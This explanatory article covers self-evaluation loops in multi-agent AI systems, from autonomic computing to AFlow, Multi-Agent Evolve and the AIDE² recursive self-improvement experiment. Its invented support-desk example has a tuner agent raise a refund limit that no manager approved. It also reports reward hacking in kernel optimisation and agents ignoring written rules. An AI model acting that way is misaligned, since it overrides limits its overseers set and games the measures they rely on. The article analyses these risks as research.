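# Self-evaluation loops in multi-agent AI systems: how agents score and adjust themselves without human review

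## Agents, feedback loops and what makes a self-evaluation loop closed

A self-evaluation loop is a cycle in which an AI system carries out tasks, measures how they went, compares the measurement with a goal and then changes itself to do better next time. Most systems that run such loops today consist of language models working as agents, often several at once with different jobs. The loop is closed when its changes last and take effect without a person approving each one. Much of the vocabulary comes from engineers, who were building machines that correct themselves long before language models existed.

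### Agents, harnesses and multi-agent systems

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it lets it act in several steps, use tools such as a search engine or a database, and keep records. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide for developers, distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses the next step based on the result of the last one, from workflows, in which the developer fixes the order of the steps in advance.

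The harness is the program around the model. It assembles the prompt, passes the model's requests to the tools, stores the memory and runs the checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together. So an agent can get much better or worse while its model stays the same, when a person or an automated process changes the harness.

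*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a collection of autonomous agents that interact in a shared environment to reach goals beyond any single one of them. The agents have different roles. One might plan, another write code and a third check it. Some systems have a fixed chain of command, some have a manager agent that assigns the work, and in others the agents interact as peers. Developers usually use several agents for specialisation and speed. In self-evaluation, this also allows one agent to do the work, another to grade it and a third to make the changes.

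Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, finds at least three meanings of "loop" in this field: the ordinary loop in a computer program, the agent's inner cycle of calling a tool and reading the result, and an outer loop that a person writes and gives to the harness, with a trigger, a goal, a check, a stopping rule and a memory. An agent can repeat any of these many times without changing, but a self-evaluation loop has to change the agent.

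### From the thermostat to autonomic computing

Someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. The sensor reads 18, so the thermostat compares the two numbers and switches the heating on. The room warms up, and the sensor reads the temperature again. Control engineers call this a closed loop because the result of the action becomes an input. A heater on a timer is an open loop because it runs for a set time whatever the temperature.

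The thermostat changes the room's temperature but not its own settings. A self-tuning controller can also change its own parameters, where a parameter is anything about the system that the loop can change. For example, if the room keeps overshooting to 21 degrees because the radiators stay hot after the boiler stops, the controller can learn to cut the boiler at 19. The householder's target remains 20 degrees.

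IBM applied this idea to computer systems in 2001 because it was worried about their complexity. Software environments ran to tens of millions of lines of code, and skilled people had to install, tune and repair them by hand. Paul Horn, then the company's head of research, proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate and temperature without conscious attention. In its manifesto on autonomic computing (2001), IBM wrote that the problem had less to do with "thinking machines" than with automating the daily running of computers.

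*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) sets out an architecture that pairs each managed element, such as a database or server, with an autonomic manager. The manager monitors the element, analyses the readings, plans a response and executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge throughout. Engineers call this loop MAPE-K. In one pass, as *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2005) describes it, the manager monitors the variables of interest, analyses how far they stay within agreed bounds, and calls on a planner only if they do not. The manager uses feedback control, as a thermostat does, and *Self-Managing Systems* (Diao, Hellerstein and colleagues) explores how far control theory could serve as the foundation for such systems.

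Kephart and Chess illustrate the cycle with an accounting system that upgrades itself. It installs five new modules. Minutes later, regression tests, which rerun old cases to check that the results are still correct, find faulty output in three of the modules. The system immediately returns to the old version, uses its log files to identify which of the three modules probably caused the fault, and sends a report to a human developer. Language-model agents now run loops built around the same steps of trying a change, testing it and then keeping or reversing it.

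In these systems, people supply the goals and constraints, called policies, and the machines work out the settings. Kephart and Chess thought this would greatly reduce human error but magnify the consequences of any mistake people made in stating the goals. They also expected such mistakes to be hard to trace, because policies affect the system only indirectly. Kephart added that in a system with many learning parts, each part's learning changes the conditions under which the others learn, so the whole system may never settle.

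*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) still describes self-adaptive software in the standard way, as a managing system that adjusts a managed one to meet goals that users define. Language-model agents make the two less separate, because the managing system may itself be an agent with a prompt and a memory, which the loop could in principle change too.

### Execute, measure, evaluate, adjust

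A self-evaluation loop has four steps. First, the agents execute their ordinary tasks. (In IBM's cycle, "execute" means carrying out the planned correction.) Second, a measuring step turns what happened into a score, which may be a number or a verdict such as pass or fail. Third, an evaluating step compares the score with the goal or a proxy for it. Fourth, an adjusting step changes some parameter, and an acceptance rule determines whether the change stays.

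Measurement and evaluation are separate steps, though many papers use one word for both. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, a reading of 18 is a measurement, and "too cold" is an evaluation that depends on the 20-degree target. The two steps also fail in different ways. A broken sensor gives a wrong reading, while a badly chosen target can make the evaluation wrong even when the reading is correct.

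Even the measuring step can be difficult. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript, the full record of what it wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A travel-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If the measuring step looks only at the closing message, it will give full marks even when no reservation exists.

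Fang and colleagues write the whole search as one line, which in plainer notation reads:

$$A_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{A \in S} O(A, I)$$

Here $A$ is a configuration of the agent system, $S$ is the set of configurations the loop may try, and $I$ is the task description and data. The function $O$ gives each configuration a score, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the configuration with the highest score. Fang and colleagues call $O$ the evaluation function, although in the terms above it does the measuring. The formula has no separate symbol for what the people in charge want, so their goals enter it only to the extent that somebody built them into $O$ or the limits of $S$.

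### Three conditions for a closed loop

Plenty of systems go through these four steps in some form without running themselves. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a security analysis, draw the line with three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The changes are directed. A signal of success, such as a reward, a written critique or an outcome in the world, steers them towards better performance.
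2. The changes persist across sessions, so that what the agent does in future depends on them and not only on the text of the current conversation.
3. The agent controls the process. It decides when to change and what to change, and no person has to approve each step. People may still set outer limits, for instance on the range of changes it may try.

They also give the update as a formula:

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, \tau_t, r_t)$$

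The state $\theta_t$ is everything about the agent that can change at step $t$, from its prompts to its model weights. The trajectory $\tau_t$ is the record of what the agent did and what resulted, $r_t$ is the feedback, and $f$ is the procedure that turns these into the next state. Parts of $f$ can themselves be part of $\theta_t$. Unlike a thermostat, a loop of this kind can change its own update procedure.

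Lin and colleagues describe a loop that begins with a bootstrap stage, which sets the agent's starting state. In each round after that, the agent proposes candidate changes, evaluates them, commits the winners to its lasting state and uses the result to serve users. A human sign-off, if there is one, would most naturally come just before the commit.

The third condition is probably a little too strict. Taken literally, it would exclude a loop that an employee starts by hand every Monday, since the agent did not decide when to run. Macedo examined fifty loops in a public catalogue and found that a person triggers 78 percent of them. But starting a loop is not the same as approving its output, and a manual start is no safeguard if the changes go live unread. For oversight, the part of the condition that matters is that no person approves the changes.

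This definition of "closed" is narrower than the one in control engineering, where any system with feedback counts as closed. A household thermostat is closed in the engineering sense but not here, because it never changes itself.

### Boundary cases

| Case | Directed | Persists | No approval of each change | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model revises one answer until a critic passes it | yes | no | yes | no |
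| A memory stores every conversation | no | yes | yes | no |
| Developers train a model on human ratings | yes | yes | no | no |
| A loop drafts a change and a person signs it off | yes | yes, once approved | no | no |
| A loop tests its own changes and installs the winners | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first row describes what Anthropic calls the evaluator-optimizer pattern. One model call writes a translation, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats until the second call finds no more problems. This improves the translation but doesn't change the system that handles the next text. The difference between this pattern and a persistent loop is small, roughly one saved file. In Macedo's account, the Self-Refine method revises an answer in place, while Reflexion turns failed attempts into written lessons that the agent uses next time. According to Lin and colleagues, Reflexion meets all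 three conditions.

Coding agents are a confusing case. An agent that works through the night until all the tests pass makes lasting changes to the software it is working on, but not to itself, unless that software is its own harness.

A memory that stores everything does not meet the direction condition, because no signal of success decides what goes in. This distinction is also narrow, since the same memory becomes directed if the system keeps only the conversations that customers rated five out of five. An undirected memory falls outside the definition but can still do harm, because bad examples in it can shape what an agent does.

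Lin and colleagues give InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on people's judgements of its answers, as an example of training on human ratings. This loop is open because people ran the tuning. Customer ratings can drive a fully closed loop, because the people who give them need not control the changes that follow.

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) applies the IBM cycle to the assistant that NVIDIA runs for its more than 30,000 employees, and calls the result a closed-loop system. The team collected 1,224 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from employees, 495 of them negative. The service handled about 2,000 queries a week, so if the ratings all date from the three months of the study, only about one query in twenty was rated. Staff then read 250 of the complaints by hand, decided which faults to fix, trained replacement models and released them in stages.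 The loop is directed and its changes persist, but it is not closed in the sense of Lin and colleagues because people control every stage.

The team used an LLM judge, a language model acting as grader, to look for questions sent to the wrong department's expert. It flagged 140 questions, of which only 32 had actually been misrouted. Without the gates, the system would have accepted every flag and trained on 108 false corrections.

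That leaves the loop that ends in a proposal. Kephart and Chess expected autonomic systems to pass through this stage: at first they would only gather information for administrators, then they would suggest actions, and as trust grew they would take the lower-level decisions themselves. Technically the last move is tiny. Everything up to the commit is already automatic, and deleting the sign-off closes the loop without touching another line of code. Keeping a supervisor at a dashboard does not reopen it. Macedo describes such a person as "on the loop", stepping in when something looks wrong, as opposed to "in the loop", approving each consequential action before it runs. By the time the dashboard shows a change, customers are already dealing with it. (How carefully people read what they approve is a separate matter.)

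### A support desk, worked through

This example and its numbers are invented. An online shop runs its support desk with three agents. The responder agent answers customers and can pay refunds of up to $50; a human employee handles larger ones. The grader agent sorts the finished conversations by topic and reports the average customer rating, from 1 to 5, as the week's score. The tuner agent can change the responder's prompt and settings, including the refund limit. The managers want to settle complaints fairly at a cost the shop can afford, and they have set the loop's target at an average rating of 4.5. The loop keeps a change if the next week's average is higher and otherwise reverses it.

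In the execute step, the desk handles 1,000 conversations in the first week. We assume that every customer leaves a rating, which is more feedback than a real shop would probably get. Of these conversations, 800 have nothing to do with refunds and average 4.2. Another 120 customers ask for refunds of $50 or less, get them at once and give an average rating of 4.5. The last 80 ask for more than $50, have to wait for an employee and give an average rating of 2.5.

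Measure: the grader computes the score.

$$\frac{800 \times 4.2 + 120 \times 4.5 + 80 \times 2.5}{1000} = 4.10$$

Evaluate: 4.10 is 0.40 short of the target, and the grader's breakdown by topic puts the unhappiest customers among the large refunds.

In the adjust step, the tuner raises the limit to $100, which covers 60 of the 80 customers who had to wait. The mix of customers is the same in the second week, and 180 of them now get their money immediately.

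$$\frac{800 \times 4.2 + 180 \times 4.5 + 20 \times 2.5}{1000} = 4.22$$

The score has gone up by 0.12, so the acceptance rule keeps the new limit. No manager has seen it.

Those 60 claims average $80 each. In the first week, employees checked them, refused half and paid out $2,400. In the second week, the responder paid all 60, for a total of $4,800. The shop is spending an extra $2,400 a week on claims that a person would have refused. Some of the gain in ratings comes from better service, because customers with good claims no longer wait, and some comes from paying the extra claims, but the average rating does not separate the two.

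The managers might think $2,400 a week is a fair price for happier customers, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But nobody has asked them, and because the score contains no term for cost, the loop would have kept the change even at ten times the price. The loop is also likely to continue, because the average is still below 4.5 and the most obvious unhappy customers left are the 20 whose claims exceed $100.

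All three conditions hold because the ratings direct the change, the new limit stays in the settings, and no person approved it. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, $\theta_t$ contains a limit of \$50, $\tau_t$ is the week's 1,000 conversations, $r_t$ is 4.10, and $\theta_{t+1}$ contains a limit of \$100.

The set-up is plausible. Anthropic names customer support as one of two especially promising uses for agents, notes that software can handle refunds, and mentions companies that charge only for successful resolutions. Its later guide to testing includes an illustrative refund case with a frustrated customer. To pass, the support agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100, send a confirmation and show some empathy, which a model judges. The test enforces the cap, so an agent that refunds 150 fails, whereas the tuner in the invented shop can change the cap like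 any other parameter. If the managers had put their $50 limit in the grader's check instead, and prevented the tuner from changing that check, raising the agent's limit would have lowered the score.

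## What the loop can change, from a prompt to the agent's own code

In the invented support desk, the tuner changed only the refund limit. The same loop could have reworded the responder's instructions, added an agent to check claims, retrained the model on the week's conversations or edited the program that runs all three agents. Fang and colleagues divide an agent system into parts like these and find that most existing methods adjust only one of them. Some adjust two together, such as the prompts and which agents pass work to which.

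A manager could understand the new refund limit at a glance and restore the old one. Retraining the model could change billions of numbers, none of which means anything by itself. What the loop may change therefore largely determines how much a person could check.

### The update rule

The formula from Lin and colleagues covers all of these changes:

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, \tau_t, r_t)$$

As before, $\theta_t$ is the changeable state, $\tau_t$ the record of what happened, $r_t$ the feedback and $f$ the update procedure. Feedback may be one number or a page of criticism, and $f$ may receive the whole record or only a summary. The amount of detail matters a lot when the state is a complicated program. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that optimisers given only scores stall near their starting point, while those that can search the full logs find faults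 that recur across dozens of earlier runs.

In most systems that edit text or code, $f$ consists of a proposal followed by a test:

$$\theta' = p(\theta_t, \tau_t, r_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \theta' & \text{if } g(\theta') > g(\theta_t) \\ \theta_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is whatever drafts the change, usually a language model, and $g$ is the score a version gets when the system tests it. The right-hand part is the acceptance rule. If the test is reliable, the loop will make progress even if most of the changes $p$ drafts are wrong.

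Some updates have no such test. The multi-agent systems survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent's memory update as $m_{t+1} = \psi(m_t, h_t)$, where $m_t$ is the memory and $h_t$ is the latest episode: what the agent observed, what it did and what its tools returned. This simple case of the general rule has no separate term for feedback. One example is a memory that stores every conversation.

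In most loops, $f$ is not part of $\theta_t$. The shop's tuner can change the responder, but its own prompt and acceptance rule stay as the developers wrote them. Suppose the tuner could also edit the acceptance rule. Weekly ratings fluctuate, so it might reasonably relax "keep a change if the average rises" to "keep a change unless the average falls by more than 0.1". The average could then fall by 0.1 a week, from 4.2 to 3.2 in ten weeks, without the rule rejecting a change. Under the old rule, a refund limit that lowered the ratings would have lasted a week, but a bad acceptance rule can last indefinitely because it replaces the rule that would have reversed it.

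Changing $f$ is attractive because a better $f$ improves every later update. A few systems do this, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents edit the code that they use to make their edits. People often call this recursive self-improvement, though they use the term loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey by Wen and others, argues that repeated optimisation alone does not qualify. The survey concludes that, in limited settings, systems have improved how they produce updates, but that nobody has yet established improvement that reliably accelerates.

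### Prompts and roles: Yuksel and Sawaf

The shallowest changes are to the instructions that tell each agent its job. *A Multi-AI Agent System for Autonomous Optimization of Agentic AI Solutions* (Yuksel and Sawaf, 2024) proposed a team of agents that revises these instructions for another team. The fuller version by Yuksel, Castro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) lists agents for refinement, execution, evaluation, modification and documentation, and its description of the cycle adds two more, for forming hypotheses and selecting winners.

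The cycle starts with a working system, for example one that writes market research. A language model reads the system's code and derives criteria for judging its output, such as clarity and depth of analysis. People can revise the criteria but do not have to. The execution agent runs the system, and the evaluation agent, which uses the small model Llama 3.2-3B, scores the result. The hypothesis agent then suggests changes to the roles, tasks or order of work, and the modification agent writes them into the code. After another run and evaluation, the selection agent keeps the new version if its score is higher. The refinement agent manages the whole cycle.

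In one report from the market research case, the hypothesis was that specialists would do better than a generalist. The loop created a "Market Identification Specialist" with search tools and a "Consumer Needs Analyst" with a tool for reading websites, and added a final task to check and combine their findings. The old system had named two potential markets, Indian online retail and sustainable steel, while the new one named seven, including pet care and smart homes. The comparison describes the new output's strengths under five headings, and the reason given under nearly all of them is that it named more markets.

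That is weak evidence that the market research improved, because nobody checked whether the seven markets were promising, and a client might well prefer two good ones. Across the case studies, the evolved systems have median scores near or above 0.9, but the loop's own evaluator assigned those scores, using criteria that a model may have written. Yuksel and colleagues acknowledge that the agents cannot notice a missing criterion on their own.

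The printed algorithm also has a mistake. It should stop when an improvement becomes too small to matter, but it updates the best score before measuring the difference. The difference is then always zero after an accepted change, so the loop as printed stops after its first improvement. The code that produced the case studies may be different.

### Workflows: AFlow's tree search

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for a good workflow. Each workflow is a short program made of nodes, which are calls to a language model, each with its own prompt. Ordinary code connects the nodes, so the program can branch, repeat a step, or run several calls and take a vote. The search can change the prompts and the connecting code, but not the model or its settings. It can also use ready-made blocks, called operators, for common steps such as reviewing and revising an answer.

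The method is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from programs that play Go. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and the branches below it are edited versions. Zhang and colleagues first set aside a fifth of the questions for validation and run a blank template on them five times. They keep the questions on which its scores vary most, presumably because a question that every attempt gets right cannot separate a good workflow from a bad one. The search then repeats four steps:

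1. Select. The program picks an existing workflow to build on, usually one with a high score.
2. Expand. A language model reads that workflow, the list of edits already tried on it and logs of its wrong answers, and writes one new edit.
3. Execute. The program runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and takes the average score.
4. Backpropagate. It records the edit, the score and whether the edit helped, so that the next attempt from the same parent can use this information.

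The selection step has a formula:

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \frac{\exp(\alpha (s_i - s_{\max}))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(\alpha (s_j - s_{\max}))}$$

The $n$ candidates are the best few workflows so far and the blank template. Candidate $i$ has score $s_i$, and $s_{\max}$ is the highest score. The first term gives every candidate the same small chance, and the second favours high scores. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and $\alpha$ to 0.4. If three candidates score 90, 85 and 80 percent, their chances of being chosen are about 76, 16 and 8 percent. The weakest is still chosen about once in thirteen rounds, which keeps the search from only refining one early idea.

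On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the search began with a single model call. It added operators in rounds 2 and 3 and improved prompts in rounds 8 and 10. Other edits lowered accuracy. In round 5 it tried a reviewer that changed answers without any reasoning of its own, and in round 14 it tried rephrasing each problem first, but the rephrasing focused too much on the word "discount". The search kept the failed versions in its tree as a record of what not to try.

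Averaged over six benchmarks, the workflows AFlow found scored 80.3, against 76.0 for the best hand-designed method and 72.8 for a single call to the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The search added less than a point on GSM8K, where a single call already scored 92.7, but almost twelve points on a set of short programming tasks. The model dates from 2024, so the scores themselves are out of date. Searching is cheap. Another team paid about 44 US dollars to run AFlow for 20 rounds for *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025). Later systems have made the search more elaborate. *HierFlow* (2026), for example, runs a small tree search for each subtask inside a larger tree search.

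A workflow also works better with the model it was found for. On one programming benchmark, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7 with the workflow AFlow found for it, but 90.8 with one found for DeepSeek-V2.5. The second score was lower than the 91.6 from a simple vote among five answers. The search is probably worth repeating when the model changes.

### Weights: Multi-Agent Evolve

AFlow produces a fixed arrangement of calls to a model and leaves the model unchanged. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) separates this kind of search from training in which several agents change their own behaviour by interacting. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such training with one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three roles. The Proposer writes questions, the Solver answers them, and the Judge scores both the questions and the answers. The roles have different prompts but share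 one set of weights.

Suppose the Proposer writes a question about probability. The Judge rates its quality, meaning whether it is clear and solvable. The Solver answers it several times, and the Judge scores each answer without an answer key. The Proposer's reward is then

$$R_P = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(R_{\text{quality}} + R_{\text{difficulty}} + R_{\text{format}}\right), \qquad R_{\text{difficulty}} = 1 - \bar{R}_S$$

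where $\bar{R}_S$ is the Solver's average score on the question, and the format reward checks that the program can find the question in the output. Half of the Solver's own reward comes from the Judge's score and half from correct formatting. The Judge earns only a format reward, for putting its score where the program can read it.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely. Chen and colleagues compute the average separately for each role, because the typical reward for a question is a poor guide to the typical reward for an answer. One update to the shared weights combines the results from all three roles, and the cycle starts again. Every update takes effect because there is no acceptance rule.

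The difficulty reward pushes the Proposer towards questions that the Solver gets wrong, which can include bad questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound but easy question has a quality of 0.9 and the Solver averages 0.9 on it. The Proposer earns (0.9 + 0.1 + 1)/3, or 0.67. For a muddled question with a quality of 0.2, on which the Solver averages 0.1, the Proposer earns (0.2 + 0.9 + 1)/3, or 0.70. Chen and colleagues exclude questions with a quality below 0.7 from the Solver's training pool, which prevents most of the damage, but in their algorithm the Proposer still collects the reward for them.

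The Judge's reward does not depend on whether its verdicts are right. Yet those verdicts change during training, because the Judge shares its weights with the other two agents. In the update rule, $r_t$ therefore comes from a model whose weights are part of $\theta_t$. Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.54 percent on benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. These benchmarks are outside the loop, so the gain is not just a result of the Judge becoming more generous. It is unclear whether the method works as well on much larger models.

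### Why code can do what a prompt cannot

Shah and Kathrotia divide the harness into four editable parts: context and memory management, control of the agent's turns, the interface to its tools, and the checks that run before it finishes. They then compared ways of improving a 142-line harness. The agent had to fix bugs in real software across 60 tasks, 40 of which were reserved for a final test.

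The original harness solved 2 of the 40 tasks. The agent usually used up its twelve turns rereading long files, and otherwise it tended to declare itself finished without changing anything. One method let an optimiser add written rules to the agent's instructions. The first rule forbade finishing with an empty or untested change, but the agent ignored it. On the tasks from an unfamiliar code base, the share of runs that ended without a proper check rose from 15 to 30 percent, and the agent solved only 1 of the 40.

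Another method let the optimiser rewrite all four parts at once. This solved 17 tasks but used about four times as much text per task as the original, mainly because the new code let the agent run for 28 turns. The last method changed one part at a time and tested each change on separate tasks, under a limit on cost. It solved 16 tasks with less than half as much text as the original. Its new code prevented the agent from finishing until the files had changed, compiled and passed a test run, and no run bypassed this check.

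The last two methods differ by one task, so their accuracy is effectively the same. The gap between written and enforced rules is much harder to attribute to chance. The same distinction applies to limits on the loop itself. A tuner can ignore a prompt that tells it to leave the refund cap alone, but a check in code it can't edit will stop it from changing the cap.

### AIDE², an agent that rewrites research agents

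The fullest published test of a loop that edits agent code comes from Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes AIDE², which has one loop nested inside another.

In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task with a measurable result, such as training a model to make accurate predictions. It writes a candidate solution, runs it, sees a public score and writes another. It repeats this until it has spent a fixed sum of money, which covers the language model and the computing time to run the solutions. It then submits the solution it considers best, and the system scores that solution on private data the agent has never seen.

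The average private score over all the tasks is the agent's grade:

$$g(a) = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_T}{T}$$

Here $a$ is the agent, $T$ is the number of tasks, $s_1$ is the private score of the solution the agent submits for the first task, $s_2$ is the score for the second, and so on. The tasks cover machine learning, hard combinatorial problems like those in programming contests, and improving other agents' harnesses. The system runs each task several times and averages the results.

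In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of the research agents produced so far and rewrites the current best one. The rewritten agent goes through the whole inner loop. It becomes the starting point for the next rewrite only if its grade is higher than the current best agent's.

This design guards against false progress in two ways. Every agent gets the same budget, so a rewrite cannot win by using more resources, and the acceptance rule uses private scores, so fitting the public data better is not enough. Over three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a loop using public scores would have favored them over that agent.

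The starting agent, AIDE₀, was a stripped-down version of an earlier Weco agent. The outer agent was Weco's production system, which the company's staff had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while all the inner agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In eight days without human intervention, the outer agent made 99 proposals, and the acceptance rule kept seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the production system when tested as an inner agent.

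About three-fifths of the gain was therefore catching up with what Weco's engineers had already achieved. The rest is harder to interpret, because the loop had 99 attempts at these tasks and the production system had not been tuned to them in the same way. Grades are also noisy. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 between two agents as within the noise, and the seven accepted rewrites gained an average of only about 0.011 each, so one or two may have been luck. Two other runs also produced gains, but one accepted only two rewrites and the other only four.

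### What the seven changes did

The old agent, AIDE₀, always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, maintains five strategies, including "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and divides its budget between those that have worked well and those it has tried less often. Every fifth step, it takes the best solution found so far and continues from it with a different strategy.

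AIDE₈₅ also puts a short summary of its past attempts into each prompt, whereas AIDE₀ included the full history. AIDE₀'s prompts kept growing, and some runs crashed when they exceeded the model's input limit. By the end of a run, AIDE₈₅'s prompts were typically about 50 times shorter on two of the test benchmarks, which leaves room for more attempts on a fixed budget. When at least 15 percent of its attempts have failed with errors, AIDE₈₅ also includes up to three recurring error messages in the prompt as a warning.

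Some of the new code has no effect. AIDE₈₅ contains a rule that penalises candidates far from the median of the best ones, to avoid choosing solutions that scored high by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over the test runs and found that it had never changed a choice.

For one task, the private scoring script crashed on all of its test cases whenever a single case failed, and AIDE₈₅ includes a patch that prevents this. The repair was legitimate, and Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop could have exploited the fault. Still, a rewrite of the agent was able to affect how the private scoring ran.

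### Held-out benchmarks and reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether the gains were real by running four agents on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection. The table gives each average with its standard error, a measure of how much the average might vary by chance. Higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | AIDE₀ (start) | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ (final) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
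| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench, research code (percent) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The improvement over the starting agent is clear on the first three benchmarks, but the comparison with the human-built agent is closer. AIDE₈₅ easily beats the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, where the starting agent was already level with the human-built one. The two are tied on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about what one would expect from chance. WeatherBench 2 is the most interesting result because the selection tasks included nothing like weather forecasting. Both improved agents found the same family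 of changes to the forecasting program on every attempt, while the human-built agent found a comparable solution at most once in three. But this benchmark is a single task with three attempts per agent.

Better harness code can partly substitute for a better model. With a $20 budget per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash inside AIDE₈₅ scored 1858, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 inside AIDE₀ scored 1796. On MLE-Bench, the new code made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

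Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, again on a kind of task the loop had not used. The agent had to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips, and saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel looked at least slightly faster in isolation but then crashed in real use or lost more than half of its speed-up. The rate fell from 55 percent for AIDE₀ to 39 percent for AIDE₄₇ and 32 percent for AIDE₈₅. The human-built agent's rate was 39 percent.

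The test has 38 cases, so the fall is from 21 to 12, and the lead over the human-built agent is three cases. The definition covers unintentional failures to generalise as well as deliberate tricks. The result is still encouraging, since a loop that selects for high scores could easily have made the problem worse. The private scores plausibly explain the fall, because agents that fitted the public score too closely tended to lose, and AIDE₈₅ now reminds the model in every coding prompt that hidden data will decide the result. Srikanth and colleagues do not claim to know which of the rewrites caused the fall.

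### Is the improved agent a better improver?

The outer agent, which did the rewriting, never changed during the eight-day run. It edited each accepted version of the inner agent's code in turn, but none of those versions replaced it as the editor. So $\theta_t$ was the inner agent's code, while $f$, the outer agent together with the acceptance rule, stayed fixed. In their survey, Wen and others distinguish this kind of repeated optimisation from recursive improvement.

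Srikanth and colleagues tested the stronger version in a separate experiment they call an ignition test. They used AIDE₄₇, the best agent after 50 steps, to drive the outer loop in three new runs of 50 steps each, and used the human-built agent in three more for comparison. All six runs started with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to be improved. The average final grades were 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ driving the loop and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got near its final level in about 20 steps and the human-built agent in about 40. AIDE₄₇ might learn faster, but with only three runs on each side, the difference might also be chance. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that a proper answer would cost too much.

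The test suggests that AIDE₄₇ is not obviously terrible as an improver. But the loop would accelerate only if each generation were better than the last at producing the next, and the test provides no evidence of that.

### The Meta-Agent Challenge

Other agents have done much worse at building agents. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to write a program that solves problems of a given type. The agents worked in a sandbox and had practice problems of the same type with a scoring service. The five domains were competition mathematics, graduate-level science, competitive programming, software repair and long command-line tasks. The final score came from a hidden test set.

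Of 39 combinations of model and domain, only five beat the human-built baseline's average score, and two of those did so by about 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first three domains, the baseline appears to have been a minimal, untuned agent, which makes the result worse.

Results also varied widely between runs. Each combination had three attempts, and the standard deviation exceeded 0.1 in a third of the combinations, while that of the human-built baselines never exceeded 0.053. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.565 and 0.585 on the science questions and then zero on the third attempt. Some of the zeros occurred because the program had not saved its partial answers, so it submitted nothing when time ran out.

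The successful designs were simple. For reasoning problems, they queried the model many times in parallel and took a majority vote, without the elaborate planning structures common in the research literature. Lu and colleagues found that the number of times an agent called the scoring service poorly predicted how well it would do. Longer runs with more time between calls did better.

These results are compatible with those of AIDE². Agents in the challenge had to design something nearly from scratch in a day or less and submit whatever they had at the end. AIDE² started with an agent that already worked, made one change at a time, and rejected more than 90% of proposals. Its outer agent was often wrong too, but a good private test caught most of the mistakes. The challenge also used models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which newer ones have since overtaken, so its success rate is probably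 out of date. The finding about variance may hold for longer, since one lucky run can make any of these systems look good.

### Reading a change and reversing it

| What changes | What a reviewer would see | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or role | A few new sentences | Put the old text back |
| Workflow | A short program and its prompts | Return to an earlier version in the search tree |
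| Weights | A very large set of changed numbers | Restore a saved copy, and lose everything learned since |
| The agent's own code | Edited lines, possibly thousands | Restore the old code, if whatever does the restoring still works |

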